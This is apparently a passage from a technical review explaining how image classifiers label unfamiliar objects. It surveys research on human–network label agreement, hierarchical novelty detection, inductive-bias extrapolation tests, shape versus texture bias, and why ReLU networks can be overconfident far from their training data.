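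The researchers chose to show the squirrel picture as a curiosity, so it isn't evidence of how often networks agree on a label. They also ranked novel categories by the confidence each network gave them and grouped them into levels of difficulty. Except at the hardest level, no category appeared in the same group for every network. A category that one network labels wrongly with high confidence may therefore get lower confidence from another. But the rankings don't measure whether networks choose the same labels, since two networks can give an object the same label with different confidence.

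### Do people choose the same label as a network?

Engineers trying to predict a classifier's mistakes usually start by asking what the object looks like to them, which works for butterflies. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this approach on pictures with no obvious right answer. They used an image generator to blend pairs of ImageNet classes, such as a lion and a race car, and searched for blends that one network would label as the first class and another network as the second. The four networks had been trained to resist adversarial images, which some earlier work had linked to more human-like vision. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

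People agreed with each other more often than with the networks. A participant's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 85% to 87% of the time, but matched the networks' labels only 49% to 51% of the time.

The second figure is partly a result of the experiment's design. Two networks gave each picture opposite labels, so a person choosing between those labels always agreed with exactly one of them. The four scores therefore had to average about 50%, whatever people answered. The experiment does show that none of the four networks agreed with people noticeably more than the others.

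A fairer test used 17 other networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They matched individual people 67% of the time, while people matched each other 81% of the time. Human judgement is therefore a useful guide to these networks' labels, but it is wrong about a third of the time, even with only two options. The blends are not true novel categories, and labels for ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects might be easier or harder to predict.

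Results on distorted photographs are similar. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes people and networks made on images that had been blurred, faded or otherwise degraded. One of their measures, misclassification agreement, is how often two observers give the same wrong label to images they both get wrong. With mild distortion, several networks agreed with people almost as much as two people agreed with each other, but Xu and colleagues conclude that overall no network reaches the human level. The objects in these images belonged to known classes, so the study is evidence about novel objects only by analogy.

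The most hopeful result comes from an older paper, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, in which Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked people which label a machine would give an image made to fool it. In eight experiments, people picked the machine's label from among alternatives, even for images that others had described as unrecognisable. For an engineer, this may be a better question to ask people than what a picture shows. But picking the machine's label from a few alternatives is far easier than picking it from a thousand.

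### Answering with a broader category

A classifier could avoid many wrong labels by being less specific. If it has learned several breeds of dog and is shown a new one, "some other kind of dog" is a true and useful answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, built classifiers that can answer this way. The known classes sit in a tree under broader categories such as "cat", "dog" and "animal", and the goal is to give each novel object the most specific category in the tree that fits.

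Their top-down method puts a small classifier at every branching point of the tree. Suppose the picture shows an Angora cat, and the only cats in the tree are Persian and Siamese. The first classifier gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", so the method moves down to "cat". The classifier there gives 55% to "Persian" and 45% to "Siamese", which is nearly an even split, so the method stops and answers "new cat". The method stops when the KL divergence between an even split and the classifier's probabilities is below a threshold. In this example, the divergence is 0.51 at the first branching point and 0.005 at the second. For this to work, the classifiers have to give even splits when nothing fits, so training also shows each of them pictures from other parts of the tree and rewards an even split.

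The other main method adds an extra label, such as "new cat" or "new animal", under every broader category and uses a single softmax over all the labels instead of descending the tree. No training pictures exist for the extra labels, so Lee and colleagues temporarily remove parts of the tree. Removing "Persian cat" lets photographs of Persian cats serve as examples of "new cat", and removing all cats lets the same photographs serve as examples of "new animal".

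Combining the two methods worked best on the three main collections of photographs. When the "new" labels are made more likely, the classifier catches more novel objects but mislabels more known ones, so the team set the balance so that it still labelled half of the known objects correctly.

| Photographs | Broader categories | Novel categories | Exact broader category found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 396 | About 16,000 | 18.8% |
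| Animals | 21 | 10 | 53.6% |
| Birds | 43 | 50 | 43.3% |

These scores count only the closest broader category as correct, so labeling an unfamiliar cat "new animal" counts as an error. Many of the errors were near misses of this kind. Still, a classifier that gets half of the known objects wrong is too inaccurate for most products.

The approach also relies on things that are close in the tree looking alike. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that they generally do, but there are exceptions. If a classifier mistakes an osteospermum flower for a sea urchin, the top-down method starts down the animal branch and cannot backtrack, so even its broader answer will be wrong.

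Accuracy on broad labels can easily overstate how well a classifier handles unfamiliar species. *A novel approach to navigate the taxonomic hierarchy* (2025) reports a test of one network on four plant species that were missing from its training. The network got the phylum right 81% of the time, the class 72% and the order 46%. But all four species belong to the same phylum and the same class, so a program that gave every plant those two labels would have scored 100% on both.

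Researchers are still working on how to find the right place in the tree for a new object. *ProHOC* (2025) trains a separate network for each level of the tree and combines their probabilities, so that at every branching point the object either belongs to one of the branches or is new there. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) addresses the same task.

In some fields, a broad label can be combined with other information to recover the exact one. *ChiroEcho* (2026), a system that identifies bats by their calls, was trained without two species of pipistrelle. Its species classifier mostly labelled them as other pipistrelles that sound similar. But the system also identifies the genus, and when the researchers combined the genus with the place of the recording, it identified the right species in 69.5% of recordings for one and 95.4% for the other. This worked because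 zoologists already knew which pipistrelles live where, so a species that nobody had described would still have been labelled as one of its relatives.

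## What do small extrapolation tests show about the features that decide the label?

Photographs differ in so many ways at once that researchers can seldom tell what caused a wrong label. When a network labels an osteospermum "sea urchin", the cause may be the radiating petals, the colour or something in the background. To narrow down the cause, researchers run extrapolation tests, in which they build objects with only two or three features, leave some values or combinations of those features out of training, and check how the classifier labels objects with the omitted values or combinations.

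### Many rules fit the same examples

The toy classifier was trained only on squares and circles. The rule "a shape is a square if it has at least two corners" fits those examples perfectly, and so does "a shape is a square if less than half of its outline is curved". The two rules give different labels to a half-disc, which has two corners and an outline that is 61% curved, and the training set gives no reason to prefer either label.

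Training data always leave some answers open like this, a problem known as underdetermination. The label then depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Nobody writes down the inductive biases of a neural network, so researchers have to infer them from the labels it gives to new inputs. (Another approach is to train several classifiers that follow different rules and see where they disagree.)

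*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) contains a small demonstration with ChatGPT. Given the pairs "Cat, 10" and "Fish, 25" and asked for the number that goes with "Bird", ChatGPT replied that infinitely many rules would fit, an answer that an ordinary image classifier can't give. After two more pairs, "Deer, 17" and "Dog, 13", it gave a rule: multiply the number of letters by the first letter's position in the alphabet, then add one. That makes Bird 9. But infinitely many rules also fit all four pairs, including one that makes Bird 50. ChatGPT's preference for a short rule is also an inductive bias, which helps if whoever set the puzzle shares it.

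### Daxes and feps

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) uses a method from psychology to measure two inductive biases separately. Feature-level bias is a tendency to learn some features more readily than others, such as shape before colour. Exemplar bias concerns how many features the learner uses. A rule-based learner uses as few as it needs to separate the categories, while an exemplar-based learner compares a new object with remembered examples on all their features.

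In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The names are made up so that people start without any knowledge of the categories. The test object is always a green circle, which training never includes, and the correct answer is "dax". Only the training examples change:

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
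|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on the preferred feature | Depends on the preferred feature |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | "Dax" | "Dax" |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | "Dax" | Undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which one the learner favours. People tend to name objects by shape, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect most people to answer "fep". Real training data can have the same structure. If no pedestrian in a set of street photographs has a bicycle and every cyclist has one, the photographs don't determine how to label a woman walking her bicycle across the road.

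In the zero-shot condition, the training set contains no circles. The green circle has the same colour as the dax and nothing in common with the fep, so both kinds of learner should label it "dax". A classifier that fails here either hasn't learned the colour rule or can't apply it to a new shape.

Partial exposure adds purple circles, labelled feps, to the zero-shot examples. Feps now come in both shapes, which confirms for a rule-based learner that shape is irrelevant. The purple circles also fit the colour rule, so a learner that already follows it has no need to change. For an exemplar-based learner, the green circle is ambiguous because it matches the daxes in colour and some of the feps in shape.

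Dasgupta and colleagues turn these comparisons into two formulas, in which accuracy means the share of green circles labelled "dax":

feature-level bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

Suppose a type of network labels 30 out of 100 green circles "dax" after cue-conflict training. Its feature-level bias is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, a moderate preference for shape. A score of +0.2 would mean an equally strong preference for colour. If the network labels 95 of the circles "dax" after zero-shot training and 60 after partial exposure, its exemplar bias is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A purely rule-based learner would have an exemplar bias of 0. Both scores are averages over many training runs, so they describe a type of network and may not fit the single copy a company installs in a car.

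### From points on a plane to faces

The team first checked the formulas on learners whose behaviour is easy to work out. Each object was a point on a plane. The horizontal coordinate determined its class, and the vertical one was a distraction. The points formed four clusters, one in each corner, and the team left the top right cluster out of training. Neither coordinate was easier to learn, so feature-level bias was zero and only exemplar bias could vary.

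A linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line, had an exemplar bias of zero. A vertical line down the middle separates the training clusters in both the zero-shot and the partial-exposure conditions, so the extra cluster makes no difference. The bias appeared when the team gave the classifier a third feature, the product of the two coordinates. It disappeared when they added a penalty that drives the weights of unneeded features to zero.

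Gaussian processes, which label a point by its similarity to the training points, had a large exemplar bias. Shortening the distance over which points count as similar increased this bias. Neural networks fell between the two. The smallest network, with one layer of two units, was more rule-based than wider ones, but beyond a certain size, adding capacity made no difference.

In the next test, a small text network had to label film reviews as positive or negative. The distractor was the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews and is equally common in positive and negative ones. When the word and the sentiment always went together in training, the network mostly relied on the word. Its accuracy on the withheld combination was 19.7%, a feature-level bias of −0.3. When no training review contained "film", the network labelled 84% of the test reviews correctly. When some training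 reviews of the opposite sentiment contained it, accuracy fell to 30.1%, which is much worse than guessing and gives an exemplar bias of 0.54. Accuracy fell this far even though the network could have ignored the word without making any extra mistakes in training.

Results on photographs of celebrities were similar but more varied. Each photograph is labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "male", "blond hair" and "mouth open", and Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on six pairs of these attributes. "Male" was easier to learn than "high cheekbones", for example, while "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" were about equally easy. These differences changed little with network size. Exemplar bias varied from pair to pair but was never clearly below zero, and the networks showed some exemplar bias even when neither attribute was easier to learn.

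Blond men are rare in the collection. A small network trained without them to tell men from everyone else labelled 60% of blond men correctly. When the team also removed the blond women from the training data, accuracy rose to 75%. For a network trained to recognize blond hair, accuracy on blond men rose from 50% to 68% when the team removed the men with other hair colours. More correctly labelled data can therefore make a classifier worse at labelling an unfamiliar combination of features, if the added photographs show one of the features but not the combination.

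People often describe misleading training data by the correlation between the distractor and the feature that matters. In the partial-exposure condition, half of the feps and none of the daxes are circles, which gives a correlation of 0.58. If 66% of the feps and 10% of the daxes are circles, the correlation is also 0.58, but networks trained on this second mixture did much better on the withheld cluster. The second mixture contains some green circles, so the test combination is no longer new. An engineer therefore can't tell from the correlation whether a combination is rare or missing.

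Extra data can also hurt transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained small transformers on rules that generate sequences of numbers. A transformer trained on only 30% of one rule's examples got the rest right. Adding 5% of another rule's examples made it fail, although larger amounts could help. Unlike the dax test, this experiment mixed two complete rules rather than a rule and a distractor.

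### Shape and texture

Ordinary photographs are like the training data for a cue-conflict test because shape and texture appear together in them. Nearly every photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues separated the two cues by making pictures with the shape of one category and the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly label these pictures by shape, but standard networks such as ResNet-50 label 70% to 80% of them by texture, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

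The preference for texture or shape can affect how a classifier labels novel objects. A classifier with labels for leopards and armchairs but none for sofas may label a leopard-print sofa "leopard" if it relies on texture, but "armchair" is more likely if it relies on shape.

Training can change how much a neural network relies on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still rely mainly on texture, but that networks also trained with language relied much more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from a training programme modelled on how human vision develops. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a classifier relies on texture without testing it.

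The usual score for these tests is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias leaves out every picture whose label matches neither its shape nor its texture. A network that gives 150 shape answers, 450 texture answers and 400 others has a shape bias of 25%. So does a network that gives 15 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 940 others. The second network is far more worrying for someone trying to predict labels, because neither shape nor texture explains most of its answers.

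The pictures also have problems. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture still contains recognisable outlines from its source picture, so a "texture" answer may really be a response to shape. In the standard pictures, the misleading texture also fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* found that removing it from the background raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores, although neither the networks nor the outlines had changed. The scores rose about as much as other networks' scores had risen after training meant to make them rely on shape.

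### What counts as shape?

Even a network that ignores texture may not use shape as a person would. It could recognize a square from its straight edges and sharp corners without registering how they fit together. Baker, Lu and colleagues tested this with circles and squares in *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020).

The researchers started with AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its thousand labels with two. They retrained it on thousands of plain outlines of circles and squares until it misclassified less than 2% of new ones. Then they showed it eight figures whose overall shape conflicted with their parts: four squares drawn with small half-circles and four circles drawn with small corners.

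The network labelled all four squares "circle" and the two large circles "square". It got only the two small circles right, perhaps because their corners were too tiny for it to detect. Its confidence was at least 96% every time. A second network, VGG-19, gave the same eight labels.

Perhaps plain outlines gave the network no reason to learn the overall shape, since the corners alone were enough. Baker and colleagues therefore retrained AlexNet on circles and squares made of straight lines, squiggles, clouds or stars. Each kind of element appeared in both shapes, so the elements no longer gave the answer away. The network did much better on the same eight figures:

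| Test figures | Labels after training on plain outlines | Labels after training on varied elements |
|---|---|---|
| Four squares made of half-circles | 4 "circle" | 2 "square", 2 "circle" |
| Four circles made of corners | 2 "square", 2 "circle" | 4 "circle" |

Its score had risen from two out of eight to six, but further tests suggested that the training data hadn't taught the network to use overall shape. Baker and colleagues cut the four figures whose labels had changed into large, disconnected pieces, so that no circle or square remained. The network gave each figure the same label as before, with about the same confidence. It also labelled a circle made of fewer, larger corners "square". The researchers conclude that the network had learned to use bigger pieces of the outline, which blur over the small elements, but still didn't register how the pieces were arranged.

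In another test they kept the overall shapes but drew them with short lines pointing in random directions. The network labelled 1,350 of 1,369 circles correctly but only 59 of 1,369 squares, so it was calling almost everything a circle. (Those counts work out at 51% correct, close to guessing. The paper gives 59.3%, apparently because it divides by the wrong total.)

The result most relevant to the texture debate is that one ResNet-50 relied less on texture but had not learned to use overall shape. It had been trained on pictures with altered textures and scored well on shape bias. After retraining on plain circles and squares, it labelled nearly every test figure "circle", including a diamond and a rectangle with extra corners sticking out of its sides. "Circle" seems to have become a default label, like "Grasper" in the classifier for surgical instruments.

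Baker and colleagues used only a few test figures, and all three networks are now old. They acknowledge that a different design or training method might do better. *Visual Anagrams* reports that newer vision models differ in how they handle whole shapes, so the result may not apply to all of them. The warning about testing is less dated. The network passed six of eight tests by using a feature that the researchers hadn't thought of when they designed the tests.

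### Do people follow rules?

Dasgupta and colleagues expect a person with partial exposure to call the green circle a "dax", but they didn't test any people. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people learn categories as rules or as collections of remembered examples, and the evidence supports a mixture of the two.

In an experiment described in *A Special Issue Introduction*, people learned made-up words for animals and plants, such as "blasimark" for an animal and "spaksvot" for a plant. All the animals ended in "k" and all the plants in "t". By that rule "blasimart" is a plant, but it looks almost exactly like the animal "blasimark", and people who said they had memorized the words tended to call it an animal.

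In *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions*, Erickson and Kruschke (1996) tested whether people label figures by rules, remembered examples or both. The figures varied on two dimensions. A simple rule about one dimension gave the right label for most of them, but two were exceptions with labels of their own. Training left out the most extreme figures. When people saw these later, they applied the rule, even when the most similar training figure was an exception. A model based only on remembered examples couldn't reproduce this. In a second experiment, people generalised a rule more firmly when they had seen its examples more often, which a model with rules and no memory for examples couldn't explain. Erickson and Kruschke therefore favoured a model that combines rules with memory for examples and shifts control between them.

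Exemplar theorists replied with models in which a remembered example supports its label more strongly the closer it is to the new object, and some features can count for more than others. Suppose each example's support is exp(−2D), where D adds up the weights of the features that don't match and the weights sum to one. In the partial-exposure condition with one example of each kind, if colour and shape have equal weight, the green circle gets 0.37 in support of "dax" and 0.37 + 0.14 in support of "fep", so the model answers "dax" 42% of the time. If colour has 90% of the weight, it answers "dax" 73% of the time. An exemplar-based learner that attends mostly to colour can therefore look a lot like one that follows a rule.

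The exemplar theorists also suspected that the display had affected the results. The original experiment had shown each figure with numbers giving its exact measurements, and people may have remembered those numbers as part of the figure, which would have changed how similar the figures seemed. In that experiment's full results, people gave an exception's label to 11% of test figures close to the exception and 10% of figures further away, so similarity made almost no difference. A repeat without the numbers gave 34% and 4%, much as an exemplar model would predict. The dispute continued, and a later experiment, *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008), again found that people extended a rule in a way that a hybrid model could match but an improved exemplar model couldn't.

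The objects used in a test also affect how people categorize them. According to *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, people use rules when the objects are easy to confuse and remembered examples when they are distinct.

People also differ in how they extrapolate. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave the same participants several tasks that can be learned either through a rule or by remembering examples. In one, they learned to predict one number from another. The correct answer fell as the input rose from 80 to 100, then rose again up to 120, making a V. The test used inputs well outside that range. Of the 71 people who had learned the training examples well enough, 43 gave fairly flat predictions that stayed within the range of answers they had already seen. Another 16 continued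 the V. The remaining 12 followed a zigzag that reverses direction every 20 steps, which fits the training data just as well.

People who looked for rules in one task tended to do so in the others, and this tendency was unrelated to working memory. The correlations between tasks were modest, though, and Herzog and Goldwater note that simple prompts can get people to switch strategy. In all four tasks that classified people as rule or exemplar learners, most were exemplar learners, so it is too simple to contrast rule-following people with example-matching networks. If an engineer asks a colleague for the obvious label for an unfamiliar object, the answer will depend partly on which strategy the colleague uses.

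### Two clean features are not a street scene

Small tests show which features a learner used, but the learner may have learned others too. In *Now you know it, now you don't* (2014), Conaway and Kurtz taught students two categories of house-like figures that differed in both the door and the roof. When shown new combinations of doors and roofs, 58 of 69 students relied on only one feature. The researchers then showed them doors and roofs separately. On average, those 58 students did better than chance on the feature they had ignored, and 13 of them did better on it than on the one they had used.

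Networks may similarly contain information that they don't use. Baker and colleagues retrained AlexNet in two ways, adjusting either every layer or only the weights that connect its existing features to the labels, and got nearly identical results. The features that improved its answers were apparently there from the start, and retraining only gave them more influence. A label in an extrapolation test is therefore evidence about those final weights, but a poor guide to the full set of features the network computes.

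The tests also show little about how a classifier would label wholly new kinds of object. A green circle is an unfamiliar combination, but it has a correct label, and its colour and shape are both simple. The three conditions don't show what a classifier would do with an orange triangle. Even if we know that the classifier uses colour, the label depends on whether its boundary groups orange with green or with purple, and no training example is relevant to that.

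Two yes-or-no features make four combinations, so a researcher can train on three and test the fourth. Real scenes have far more features. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, and the features of a street scene aren't listed in advance. The tester has to guess which ones matter, and nobody initially considered the one AlexNet used, a piece of outline of a certain size. Results also don't carry over from one pair of features to another, since both biases varied widely among the six pairs of facial attributes.

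A small test is most useful when engineers already suspect a particular feature. Suppose they worry that a classifier recognizes pedestrians partly by the crosswalk under their feet. They can train a copy without any pictures of people away from crosswalks, then count how many of those people it labels "pedestrian". A low count would confirm the suspicion, while a high count would rule out the crosswalk, at least for that training set. Even then, the label could depend on the bicycle, the darkness or anything else in the scene that they had not thought to vary.

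## How confident is the classifier in the wrong label?

Two classifiers may both label a sofa on the road "car", one with 35% confidence and the other with 99.9%. Planning software could reasonably ignore the first label and act on the second, so a useful prediction of a mistake includes the classifier's confidence in it. A well-known proof that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data seems to conflict with well-known experiments in which outputs became less confident as inputs became more unusual.

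Pictures of real novel objects tend to land in between. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained one network on CIFAR-10, with its ten kinds of object, and another on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred different ones. They then measured each network's average confidence on pictures from other collections:

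| Pictures | Network with 10 classes | Network with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 94.9% | 75.1% |
| Objects from the other CIFAR collection | 76.4% | 56.0% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| *Even split between all classes* | *10%* | *1%* |

Confidence is lower for novel objects than for known ones, but still far above an even split between the labels. It also doesn't match how strange the pictures look to a person, since both networks were more confident about blurred noise than about real objects. The match was closer for a network for handwritten digits, whose average confidence was 99% on digits, 82% on letters, 65% on clothing and 49% on grey photographs.

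### A proof that confidence can approach 100%

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For almost any input, multiplying all its numbers by a large enough factor brings the network's confidence in some label arbitrarily close to 100%.

The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on, passing its number through, or off, outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. The patterns of on and off units divide the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own set of weights. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear (strictly, piecewise affine, because of the constants).

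Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it along a straight line through these regions. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. The line must therefore eventually reach a region it never leaves. In that region, every logit is α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. Unless two classes have identical weights there, one class almost always has the largest slope, and its lead over the others grows linearly with α.

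Suppose there are two classes, with slopes of 5 and 2 and no constants, so that the gap between the logits is 3α. At α = 1 the gap is 3, and the confidence is exp(3) / (exp(3) + 1), or 95.3%. At α = 2 the gap is 6 and the confidence 99.8%. At α = 10 the gap is 30, and the confidence falls short of 100% by about one part in ten trillion. (The toy classifier has the same three gaps for a triangle, a hexagon and a polygon with thirty corners.)

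Engineers often make a classifier less confident by dividing all its logits by some number, but a large enough input still produces high confidence. Dividing by ten shrinks a gap of 30 between two logits to 3, but multiplying the input by ten restores the gap to 30.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, an older design that scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data. High confidence there comes from the way ReLU networks extend their straight pieces, so other classifiers needn't share it.

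Many newer networks replace ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, which the theorem doesn't cover. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the outputs of GELU networks also grow without limit. They trained fifteen small networks to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of fourteen networks kept growing in both directions, eventually along straight lines. These networks output a number rather than a label, so the test doesn't measure confidence directly. But Hein's proof relies on straight-line growth in the logits, and smooth units evidently don't prevent such growth.

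### Experiments in which outputs became more cautious

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs grew more alike and drifted towards one fixed output. This was usually close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. In symbols, the OCS is the output f that minimises

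(L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)) / N,

where y₁ to y_N are the correct answers for the N training examples and L is the loss, the penalty for a wrong or uncertain output.

Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the network gives probability p to the correct label. If a network had to give the same output for every input, it would minimize its average training loss by giving each label a probability equal to that label's share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, the best constant output is the average of the correct answers in the training data.

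Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight collections and tested them on altered or unfamiliar versions:

| Training data | What changed in the test |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial corruption |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches in one test, other artistic styles in another |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and paintings |
| Skin lesions, with a number to predict | Patients from other countries |
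| Faces, with an age to predict | Blur |
| BREEDS, 17 classes of living things | Unseen subtypes of the same classes |
| BREEDS, 26 classes of non-living things | Unseen subtypes of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other people |

The OOD score measures how unusual each test set was compared with the training data. It comes from a simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, and is the average probability that this classifier gave to the correct answer, "test set", when shown test examples. For pictures, the classifier used features from a separate network already trained on ImageNet. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier couldn't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly.

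The network's outputs were closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) on test sets with higher out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. For classifiers, Kang and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence between the network's probabilities and those of the OCS. The pattern held for images and text, for several network designs and for three kinds of loss.

The OOD score can mislead, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. If a test set consisted only of the red cars from the training data, the simple classifier could easily distinguish it from the full training set, although the network would still label the cars correctly. For the Amazon result, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had got wrong. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice probably favoured the hypothesis.

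### Fading features

Their explanation is that training tends to produce layers whose weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of features, which are common in the training data. An unusual input's features match those combinations less well, so less of the signal passes through the layers.

Suppose a layer passes on only the first of two features. It passes on a signal of 10 for a familiar picture with features of 10 and 1, but only 3 for an unusual picture with features of 3 and 9.5, even though the two pictures have about the same total strength. If three layers in a row each pass on 30% as much signal as they would for a familiar picture, the final signal is less than 3% as strong as a familiar picture's.

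This leaves the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues computed the output these constants would produce alone and found it was close to the OCS. They saw the same fading in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also proved, for a simplified kind of ReLU network, that features outside a narrow set of directions lead to a weak final signal.

A later paper, *DAVIS* (2026), reports that unfamiliar images produce weaker and more uniform features than known ones. This supports the first part of the explanation but doesn't show that the leftover constants match the OCS.

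Small outputs alone can't explain "reversion", although small logits do give nearly even probabilities. Some networks predict a number along with their own margin of error, so for them caution means a larger output. Their predicted margins of error grew as the inputs became more unusual.

The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the OCS. The features grew stronger, presumably because the alterations had aligned them with the network's weights. In the network that predicts age, blurring a face moved the output towards the OCS, but adding impulse noise, which scatters specks over the picture, moved it away and raised the predicted age. Perhaps the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

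### Two kinds of distance

Hein's theorem covers inputs moved "far away" by multiplying their numbers without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera can produce such an input, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Kang's experiments instead used pictures with unusual content or appearance whose pixel values stayed within the normal range.

The toy classifier shows both effects on shapes unlike its training data. It is almost certain that a polygon with thirty corners is a square, because the polygon has far more corners than any training shape. A single straight line has neither of the features the classifier uses, corners and curves, so both logits are 0 and each label gets 50%. This matches the OCS if training included equal numbers of squares and circles.

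*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) suggests how one network could show both patterns. Its analysis of very wide ReLU networks implies that when inputs have very many dimensions, as pictures do, the output may stay nearly constant over a large region outside the training data and grow without limit only further out.

Networks can still be highly confident when pixel values stay within the allowed limit. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in pictures of random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network, 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then made the pictures valid again by cutting any value above the allowed maximum back to that maximum. At a factor of 8.1, nearly nine in ten of the values end up at the maximum. In each network,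 more than 98% of these valid pictures still got over 95% confidence.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results by arguing that each is right in its own setting. They base this partly on the fact that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit, unlike the output of a network that predicts a number. For classifiers this limit is irrelevant, because the logits can still grow and Hein's theorem predicts a probability near 100%, which the limit allows.

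They also point to normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network. One version, layer normalisation, limits the growth. For each input, it subtracts the average of a layer's numbers and divides by their spread, so making the input larger soon stops having much effect. But normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since Kang and colleagues found similar fading in networks with and without it.

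Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer-normalisation layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within a fixed bound, however large the input. In their tests on small networks that predicted numbers, the outputs levelled off with layer normalisation and kept growing without it. But a classifier with bounded outputs could still be very confident in a wrong label. With two labels and logits that never differ by more than 10, its confidence could still reach 99.995%.

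Overconfidence far from the training data also matters for classifiers that take another network's features as input, because those features can be very unusual even when every pixel is in range. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) trained a small classifier to decide whether each pixel of a street scene belonged to a known or an unknown kind of object. With ordinary training, the classifier was overconfident in regions of feature space where training examples were scarce. Its two labels were "known" and "unknown", so the result doesn't measure confidence in a label such as "car", but it suggests that reversion is unreliable in this part of a driving system.

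### When a new object shares features with a known class

Most of Kang's tests involved covariate shift, so the correct label was still one the network could choose. The unseen subtypes in BREEDS are closer to novel objects, but they too belong to classes the network had learned. The experiments therefore don't settle what happens with an entirely new category.

Neither result covers a new object that looks much like a known one. Its pixels are within the normal range, so Hein's theorem doesn't apply. If its features line up well with the weights of the known class, Kang's mechanism gives no reason to expect the signal to fade. The toy classifier's ellipse is the extreme case because it has the same features as a circle, so the classifier labels both with the same confidence.

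Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied such lookalikes, including aircraft variants missing from a classifier's training. They compared the features of ResNet-50 with those of DINOv2, a newer and stronger network, and with each accepted a label only if its confidence passed a cutoff. The share of known aircraft that were accepted and correctly labelled rose from 10% with ResNet-50 to 50% with DINOv2. But among novel aircraft labelled with at least 90% confidence, the share accepted as known also rose, from 48% to 87%.

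The last two figures show that a better network can let through a larger share of its confident mistakes. This is plausible, because features that clearly identify one aircraft may also be present in closely related aircraft. The figures don't show how common confident mistakes were, because they leave out every novel aircraft labelled with less than 90% confidence.

### When the default is itself a confident answer

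Reversion to the OCS is reassuring when there are many equally common classes, because it then means low confidence. But real collections are often uneven. Hölle and colleagues note that in driving data "road" and "sky" are very common, while "bicycle" is rare.

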